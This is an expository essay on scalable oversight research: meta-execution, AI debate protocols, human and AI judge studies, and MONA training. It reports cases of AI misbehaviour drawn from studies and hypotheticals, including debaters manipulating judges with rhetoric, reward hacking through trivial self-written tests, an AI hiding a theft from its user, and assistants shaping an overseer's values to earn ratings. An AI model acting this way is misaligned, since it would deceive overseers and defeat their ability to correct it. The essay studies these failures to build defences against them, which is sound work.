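Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to split questions. Each copy of the overseer sees a few short messages containing text and pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or copies. A copy that reads "What is the smallest element of [purple]?" does not see the list that [purple] stands for. It can follow the pointer to the next message, start a new copy, or send a message to a copy and read the reply. When it has an answer, it replies and its task ends. Each operation uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a copy that asks a question must pass on part of its budget with the question.

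A copy therefore mostly reads text that other copies wrote. An attacker controls the original input, but the copies decide how to describe it to one another, and they try to avoid descriptions that would make the next copy fail. Christiano hoped this would force an attacker to do extra work.

He tried the idea on an imaginary weakness he called a magic phrase. Suppose an overseer fails badly whenever he reads the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows it. Showing the overseer one letter at a time might not help, because after "not playing so" he could guess the rest, and thinking of the phrase could make him fail. In meta-execution, one copy of the overseer sees the word "not", another sees "solitaire", and each answers questions about its own word. Other copies combine the meanings in abstract terms, as the claim that some [x] is not currently doing some [w], so the group can use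 the sentence without any copy reading it.

A copy might still write the phrase by accident while working. The copies choose their wording partly at random so that an attacker can't easily cause this deliberately. The attacker would need to construct a situation in which the copies were likely to write those exact words despite the randomness, which seems much harder than sending the words. Occasional accidents would be chance failures, which a vote could correct. If the fatal words were as common as "one more", nothing in the scheme would help, but Christiano thought it fair to give up in that case because such an overseer was never secure enough.

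The magic phrase is an easier case because its danger lies in its wording, which the copies can change. A broken intuition is harder to deal with. A person may read a question in twenty seconds, answer it immediately, and be unable to say where the answer came from, so there is nothing to divide. Most such answers may be sound, but someone considering a thought experiment about torture in a simulated world might panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could construct an argument that depends entirely on that answer.

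Christiano suggested that the group test an intuition by putting the same question to many copies with the details varied, comparing their answers with answers to similar questions, and looking separately for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here. If one copy reacts to a thought experiment by concluding that some action is extraordinarily important, the others can treat its reaction as evidence without acting on it alone. If an intuition survived all this, Christiano was not sure what grounds anyone would have for calling it a weakness. These checks catch mistakes that depend on how someone puts the question, but they would miss a prejudice that all the copies share and apply to every version.

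Meta-execution would divide the evaluation of a compelling argument as well as its text. One copy would judge whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], without knowing what the argument was for, and another would judge whether the list of steps justified the conclusion. An argument that passed every level of review would still get through.

### An experiment with divided arguments

Christiano expected practical experience to settle much of this, since people can play the part of the copies. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, ran an experiment close to the case of the compelling argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also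 read the review, added quotations that counted against each step. Other people, who did not have the review, judged single steps. One might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and was told to assume that the subclaims were true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance, judging 20 of 51 claims correctly. With the full structure of subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. It rejected most of the true claims, but nearly all the claims it accepted were true, which mattered most to Ought. This good result depended on the rule for combining judgements, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much that other rules did far worse. Under one, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%.

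Ought examined the nine false claims that got through under a rule of that kind. In eight, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that no evidence linked his excitement to the politics. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

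This casts doubt on the idea that dividing an argument into steps makes it easy to check, because the leap was inside a single step. Smaller steps might have exposed it, and Ought expected them to help, but its results did not show whether two levels of evidence worked better than one. The experiment is weaker evidence about security, because nobody searched through thousands of arguments for ones that judges would wrongly accept, and each judge read far more than a safe set of 10⁸ inputs would allow.

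### Replacing the overseer with a table

Saunders thought readers of Christiano's proposals were confusing two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and may read as much of the input as he has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small, fixed set and passes everything else unread to other copies of himself. Most descriptions of amplification suggest the high-bandwidth version, in which people can use common sense and developers could start with existing methods. But in that version, a single corrupted copy could pass the attack on to the rest. Christiano's security claims apply to the low-bandwidth version.

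Saunders pointed out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. Developers could have a person respond once to every permitted input, record the answers in a table, and use the table from then on. Any doubt that huge numbers of copies of this table could translate a novel or judge an economic policy therefore also applies to the low-bandwidth overseer.

Christiano accepted this description. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions, and asked whether enough copies of it could still become arbitrarily intelligent. Computer processors offer some support for the idea, since they can run any program using only a small number of simple operations. But programmers write those programs, and nobody has written a table containing the habits of reasoning that would determine which question the copies ask next. Christiano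 thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would rest on a set of basic reasoning steps that people understood, rather than on a messier set learned from human behaviour.

Christiano offered evidence from a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows while the judge cannot see it. For example, one player says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears with claims about lines and angles. If the players still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested to him that a group could recognise pictures by working up from pixels. Three informal rounds are weak evidence. The players could also see the whole picture, so they knew which features to discuss, whereas a group of low-bandwidth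 overseers would have to find that out.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later asked more generally whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. He looked for a property that would guarantee a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a team lacks that property, an AI it is supposed to oversee might know something the team cannot find out, however well the team divides the work.

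Saunders concluded that the low-bandwidth version requires much more work in advance. Someone would have to define corrigibility well enough to check a division of tasks against it, and work out explicitly how to approach philosophical questions that a high-bandwidth overseer might settle by good sense. The system would learn reasoning that people had already made explicit, rather than learning to reason directly from people. Understanding this made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work. He still saw uses for high-bandwidth oversight, perhaps for limited tasks over a limited time while researchers prepared something safer.

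### What small pieces leave out

In April 2018, Dai objected that the missing knowledge includes the knowledge that makes an overseer safe. In his example, a bilingual person translates a sentence well partly because of knowledge that he cannot state and can use only when he sees the whole sentence. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the group loses that knowledge and has to fall back on dictionaries and grammar rules. Christiano accepted this loss in translation, but Dai argued that understanding a request and being helpful depend on unstated knowledge in the same way. Helping a user involves building up a picture of him, guessing what he means, and weighing his request against his values and the need to keep him in control. An overseer who sees only fragments would take words too literally and miss ambiguities.

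Ought met the same difficulty with much larger pieces. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers but also fits immature adults, and the rest of the review made it clear that they were adults. Ought described the pattern with probabilities. For a claim S, a quotation q and the full text t,

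P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judge of the quotation is reasonable to believe the claim, because the evidence against it is spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and no 200-character quotation contains enough of it. Christiano's condition that each subquestion discard information about the original question makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the discarded information might have corrected it.

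Christiano replied that a group can recover lost abilities by learning from outside sources, such as human translators. Dai objected that if the original overseers contribute little except literal-minded steps, it was unclear why developers should use them instead of training a model directly on the outside sources. He also thought the outside people would bring back his original dilemma, because large chunks could corrupt them and small chunks would leave out what the system needs. Dai concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely, at least in any way that was clear to him.

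In the discussion that followed, Dai and Christiano turned out to mean different things by corrigibility. Dai asked about an AI that hacks into a bank because its user told it to make money and it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the theft because it knew the user would correct it. Avoiding such deception might require much less knowledge of people than serving them well. Christiano therefore hoped for an overseer who starts out ignorant but never works against the user's control, and who becomes more competent as the group grows.

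Dai acknowledged that he had misread Christiano's term. But a system that understands people badly will either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like the one with the bank, and he doubted that most people would call such a system aligned. Christiano considered Dai's original post a reasonable but not decisive objection. The distinction protects part of Christiano's proposal, since an overseer who is merely ignorant can still accept correction, but it is less helpful to a user who never learns that the bank has lost money.

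Saunders suggested that developers could make up for how little each overseer sees by preparing the overseers in advance. Researchers could spend years studying how a divided question might mislead, write a manual, and test each overseer against it, in normal conditions and before any dangerous input arrives. Dai replied that an overseer trained this way, seeing only fragments, would in effect be carrying out an algorithm by hand, and he asked why developers should not simply program it. Christiano answered that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, so only a model trained to imitate it would be fast enough. He added that people answering even very small questions can express more than a hand-written program can.

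They also tried the method on a sentence that Dai chose for its hidden ambiguity, about some undisciplined children in a class who could sit still for only a few seconds at a time. Christiano's procedure goes through the ways of cutting the sentence in two, asks for the likely meanings of each half, and rates the combinations. It soon produces a plausible reading, but he admitted that the copies would have to go much deeper to find the other reading Dai had in mind. Dai also noted that the trained model has to learn linguistics to translate this way, whereas the machine learning of the time could learn to translate without being able to learn linguistics. A developer who insisted on the safer route might then fall behind one who did not.

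### Groups of well-behaved agents

Even if no copy is corrupted and every copy stays cooperative, the group as a whole may not. A copy might ask "What does the user want?", receive a description of the user's values, and then ask "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but the description is bound to be imperfect, and the behaviour that best serves it may include preventing the user from correcting it.

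In his exchange with Dai, Christiano proposed that instead of asking which behaviour is best, a copy should ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values. A copy that answers this question can allow for the chance that its guess is wrong, and can go back to the user for more information. It can also notice when its plan includes a step such as preventing the user from interfering, and reject the plan. Dai had assumed that the original wording already allowed for uncertainty, which suggests how easily a copy could make the same mistake. Christiano conceded that, besides good sense, the copies would need to know what kinds of optimisation lead to trouble, and he was relying on future research for that knowledge.

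A group can also go wrong because some ideas spread through it better than others. Suppose one copy writes advice that makes its readers more likely to repeat it. The advice will spread whether or not it helps with the task, and versions that spread better will replace those that spread less well. Christiano feared that such patterns could in effect come to pursue goals of their own. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with them, since both can work on groups as well as individuals. But he called his understanding of the problem confused and said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

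In a note added later to his 2016 proposal, Christiano said he still considered the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". One obstacle appears in his discussion with Dai. If a sealed box contains a random circuit of 20 logic gates, an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can't work out the circuit through a series of sensible small questions. At some point he has to guess and check. Machine learning finds many useful patterns by this kind of trial and error, so a group that wants to match its results needs trial and error too. Christiano called searching for ways of dividing a task that happen to work "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning, including the danger of selecting something that only appears to work.

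Dai later asked why people had almost stopped talking about security amplification and meta-execution. He searched the forum where Christiano's supporters and critics had debated them and found one passing reference in three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, whether it was so hard that nobody had new ideas, or whether there were too many problems for the number of people working on them. One reader answered that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

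## Using AI critics to protect a fallible judge

Debate lets an overseer see a misleading argument but gives a second AI system a reason to show him what is wrong with it, whereas splitting a question into small pieces protects him by keeping most of the argument out of his sight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, honest agents will tend to win, and developers can use the judge's verdicts to train agents to be honest.

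Debate also saves the judge work. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The argument ends in a million small claims, too many to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the subclaim it disputes at each level, so the judge has to settle only one of the million. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once someone supplies a proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

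Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. When competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Competition therefore brought out useful evidence, but the agents could only reveal pixels, so they couldn't use flattery or jargon. The researchers left open whether people would judge real arguments this well.

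### A flaw the judge can see and one he can't

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which relies on a shared library, and the first AI quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge could not have checked the whole program, but he can quickly check which version of the library the live system runs.

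Suppose an AI advises a city to postpone strengthening its flood wall. It argues that a hundred-year flood came last spring, so the next one is decades away. The critic answers that such a flood has a 1% chance of coming in any year, whatever happened the year before. The first AI replies that the river has flooded this badly only twice in two centuries, and that the critic wants the judge to ignore the record. The judge has always thought that a rare event is less likely just after it has happened, so he finds the critic's point strange and the record convincing, and he sides with the first AI.

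The critic found the flaw and explained it correctly but still lost. It might win with more turns, for example by asking the judge whether a coin that has just landed heads five times is more likely to land tails. If he says no, the critic can argue that the same reasoning applies to the river. If he says yes, he has the same false belief about coins, and the critic has to start again. The judge's verdict also trains both systems. The critic learns that telling the truth about floods loses debates, so it may stop telling the truth about them, and later judges may never hear the correct argument.

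In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges in this way. They had 369 people each read one debate between AI systems about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or emphasise information the judge had met early on. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had applied them equally to true and false accusations, so the rhetoric helped whichever side used it. The sample was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

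The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure does not describe ordinary debates. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. A critic that could respond to it might have done better. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so pointing out manipulation may help. But people who were already unconvinced may have found the manipulation easier to notice.

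Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This could be a serious weakness, but there were only four stories, and each used the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out an argument that a company might use to show that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that an agent that does well in debates is mostly honest. This claim fails if judges repeatedly make the same mistake, because an agent can then do well by exploiting that mistake.

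Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have looked for a form of debate that tolerates such mistakes. They model the human judge as

H: X → ΔY

H represents a human judge. It takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. The verifier, M, is a procedure that breaks a hard question into a tree of easier ones and consults H at the leaves. M(H) is the result of running M with H's answers. Running M in full would take too much work, so the debate examines only the parts that the debaters dispute.

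Asking again corrects only H's random errors, so where H is always wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The researchers assume that H makes few errors but that nobody knows where they are:

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, and ε is the largest share of them that H gets wrong.

In the modified debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob first chooses a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer. If Alice's case depends on human errors, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice needs a case that survives any changes within this limit. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as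 well as possible, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement would still hold up with a fraction ε of the answers wrong.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob can overrule it and win, even if the answer was correct. If 21 answers support her case and any 11 are enough, it still holds after Bob overrules ten. The protocol is safer because it rejects cases that depend on only a few answers, but this means rejecting some true statements.

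Bob's rule would be too long to write down because it covers every possible question, so the researchers suggest using a saved copy of Bob instead. For each question, they ask the copy whether to reject the human's answer, then reset it so that it can't adapt to earlier questions. They check that it doesn't reject too often by testing it on questions drawn from μ. The idea comes from cross-examination, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes as letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy of Bob would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which might be very hard. The researchers also don't know what happens to the guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

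A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known true answer to compare with the human's. One reply was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary answers with these gives some idea of ε if the researchers know μ, but it misses any error that the expert team shares. The other reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. This sets ε near the highest value at which the system is still useful, but the real error rate could be higher.

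Another objection is that Bob can overrule too many answers. With a million questions and ε at 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000, which might include everything anyone knows about the subject in dispute. The objector imagined replacing the human with a device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the device's answers, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer if it chose its rule after hearing the question. Alice could then win only if it could prove the answer without the device.

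The choice of μ also causes problems. A judge might answer 99.9% of everyday questions correctly, but trained debaters could steer him towards strange questions that all fall in the remaining 0.1%. He could then be wrong every time, even with the same error rate on everyday questions. Researchers can watch trained debaters to find out which questions they ask, but would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

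### Flaws that neither debater can find

A misleading argument can also win without exploiting any bias in the judge. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so Bob has to guess which range to dispute. If he guesses wrong, the judge will find that Alice's claim about that range is true.

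Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. This is an obfuscated argument, where both debaters may know there is a flaw but neither can find it. The problem isn't limited to number theory, since human debaters produced such arguments in early experiments at OpenAI.

One response is to require the debaters to write out a complete argument that a human could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocols let the honest side win with a reasonable amount of computation even when the dishonest side uses far more. But for the software change, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the parts nobody disputes.

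Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid this problem. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides that subclaim in turn. She earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of an error in Bob's estimates. At the last level, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human's answer.

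If exactly one of Alice's ten claims that a range contains no factors is false, Bob can say so and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that Alice's number is not prime. Alice can't exploit them, because it doesn't know which claim is false either. If it picks a range at random, the claim about that range is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. Splitting the false claim into ten more subclaims shrinks the error to about a hundredth, so Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

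Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. On average, a suitable Bob can beat a dishonest Alice without using vastly more computation. An honest Alice can beat any Bob if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if

Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρδ

whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most δ. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would remove the majority, so δ is 1/4 and ρ is 4. A chain of 20 steps that must all be right can have a ρ of 20. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 40% chance of failing.

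The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when the answers come from imprecise human judgement. But many sound proofs are long chains, so Alice would have to find another way to argue for them. With d levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5, and training would have to detect an advantage that small. An early version of the theory also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined as co-authors.

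### A judge whose values change during the debate

Neither result covers a judge whose values change while he listens. In the ε model, the human's answers depend only on the question. Prover-estimator debate treats human judgement as an unchanging oracle (a black box that answers questions). If an argument early in a debate changes what the judge cares about, his later answers come from a different function.

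Let H₀ be the judge before the debate and H₁ the same judge after his values have changed. The designers could count every answer on which H₁ differs from H₀ as an error. But a change in basic values may affect his answers to a large share of questions at once, far more than any useful ε would allow. The designers would also count an answer as an error if he changed it because he learned something from a sound moral argument.

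They could instead give the final question to a fresh judge who had not heard the rest of the debate. This judge would start as H₀, so the assumption would be closer to the truth. But the final question could still contain an attack, and the new judge would lack the context the earlier judge had, like the people in Ought's experiment who judged a quotation without the rest of the review.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat biased judgement, contested values and the difficulty of checking expert work as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Debate mainly addresses the last of these. It can help a judge find out whether a dam will hold, but when the debaters disagree about what matters, there may be no fact the judge can check to settle the dispute.

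### Whether people check the AI or defer to it

An overseer helped by an AI may simply accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*. They first reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model contributed to the improvement.

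The transcripts provided evidence against that explanation for one of the two tests, which covered factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This could make a person and the model more accurate together than either alone, even if nobody examined the model's reasoning. But easy questions also need less discussion, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring to the model. On the other test, which asked about long stories, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

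Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half also read an argument the model had written for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it without seeing the arguments were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who saw the arguments scored 73%, about the same as the model.

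The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually right. Half of them also received six questions that the model had written to guide their research.

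The guidance made no significant difference. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants could have done at least as well by accepting them all. Their research increased their confidence in the model's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. Several said they believed the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the guidance questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

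Overseers who defer to the AI will do well as long as the AI does, and their record will look like successful oversight. But they will approve a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so training on their ratings can't teach the AI to avoid errors. Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help using older models, and say we can learn little from their results about stronger methods such as multi-turn debates.

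### Experiments in which debate helped

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a longer form of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each about scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the 507 human participants across all the experiments began with a false belief about their subject.

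| What participants judged | Right before | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A debate, alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser's case | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate were statistically significant, but the change with a single adviser was not. People who judged a debate alone started below 50%, so some of their gain could have come from abandoning a false belief and guessing. Even after the debate, they were wrong more than 40% of the time.

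*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate was better than a single adviser, in this case for judging claims about COVID-19. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate made them more accurate and better at knowing when they were right, and they were less often persuaded to give up a correct belief. Judges with mainstream views gained the most, while sceptics became less overconfident.

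Both studies leave open whether debate helps a judge more than an adviser that chooses its own answer. Carro and colleagues made their single adviser argue for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, so trusting it was no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues recommend the harder comparison because a capable model will usually choose correctly. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten this kind of adviser when it was a leading AI model. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the claims right before reading any debate, which suggests that such an adviser would be hard to beat. A participant who asked it would probably have done much better than one who read a debate, but only because that model happened to be answering honestly.

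In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether developers can improve human ratings by giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers or letting raters talk to each other before rating. Carro and colleagues provide some early answers. Voting helped, but group discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three quarters of all judgements. Raters' confidence may be a less useful guide to accuracy once training rewards debaters for making raters confident.

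The agenda's questions also include whether more time to reflect helps raters, and whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them too closely. It calls for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for experiments on whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs change its result. Cross-examination is harder to try with human debaters, because nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind and question it later.

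Researchers also need to know why a judge reached the right verdict. Someone may reject a faulty medical answer because he dislikes its tone, then accept the same fault in a better-written answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, many with experts' notes on the exact errors. Experimenters can use these notes to check whether a critic found the real flaw or won with a bad argument. Like the dataset, the Institute's agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. Neither would show whether a debate had damaged a judge's values.

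### When the AI helper is the weak point

People are too slow to judge every output in a large training run, so developers often use an AI as the judge or critic. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI warned that these AIs can be fooled too. Its researchers had trained an AI to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. The AI won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. A system can therefore be very good at a task and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

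FAR.AI argued that the danger depends on how developers use the helper. It is greatest when the helper's verdicts serve as the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for any output that fools the helper. FAR.AI put both debate and ordinary training on a learned reward model in this category. The danger is lower when the main system only imitates examples, or when developers use the helper for a single check after training. That check becomes less safe if they adjust the training and try again after a failure, since each attempt gives the system another chance to pass by fooling the helper. FAR.AI based these ratings on its own judgement, not on measurements.

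Recent experiments confirm that AI judges are easy to mislead. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports tests of 14 AI judges on answers with and without explanations. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade had almost the same effect, 12.5 points, so an AI could mislead these judges without trying to. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when they came with an explanation.

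Debate does not reliably correct such judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also formed panels of AI judges and instructed some members to start from a false belief. When all three members were copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it more often than the only judge with the right answer gave it up. This supports using a mixture of models, although the difference was statistically clear only in panels of seven.

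AI judges also tend to make the kind of mistake that does the most harm in training, which is accepting a wrong answer and so rewarding the main system for being wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that this mistake, rather than rejecting a right answer, accounted for at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 settings examined.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model against a deliberately weakened AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and letting the model reply to the critic helped further. With a critic and a reply, the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as the one a normal judge produced with a critic alone. But the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable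 as training went on.

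## Removing the reward for influencing the overseer

Meta-execution and debate are meant to make an overseer harder to fool. Other proposals leave the overseer just as easy to fool but change the training so that an AI gains nothing by influencing the overseer.

Ordinary training can reward an AI for influencing its overseer. Suppose an assistant advises a city official on bus fares, and he rates its advice. In March it recommends which figures he should receive each week, and in June it recommends a fares policy. If it recommends a balanced set of figures in March, he rates that advice 0.8 and its June policy 0.6. If it recommends a report that contains only passenger numbers, he rates that advice 0.7 because the report looks thin. But after reading the report for three months, he cares about little besides passenger numbers, and he rates the assistant's June proposal for free buses 0.95.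 The ratings total 1.65 with the narrow report and 1.4 with the balanced figures, so a system that learns from the total will learn to recommend the narrow report.

### Rating each action when the AI proposes it

The simplest remedy is to train each recommendation only on the rating it receives at the time. The balanced report then scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.7, because the June rating no longer counts towards the March advice. Christiano's approval-directed AI, which takes the action its overseer would rate highest, already had this feature. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method and tested it on language models.

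MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i

Here rᴵ_i is the immediate reward, and rᴬ_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in later steps. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. If the official sees why a passenger survey in March would help him set fares in June, he can reward it in March.

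Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent reward hacking that needs at least two steps, such as the narrow report followed by free buses. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas MONA limits that incentive to the current state and reward.

The researchers compared the two methods in three artificial settings, using the same ratings for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another AI rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem, and the model earned further reward if its program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer, and then poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs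 that did better on separate, more thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they believe this subtly affected what it learned.

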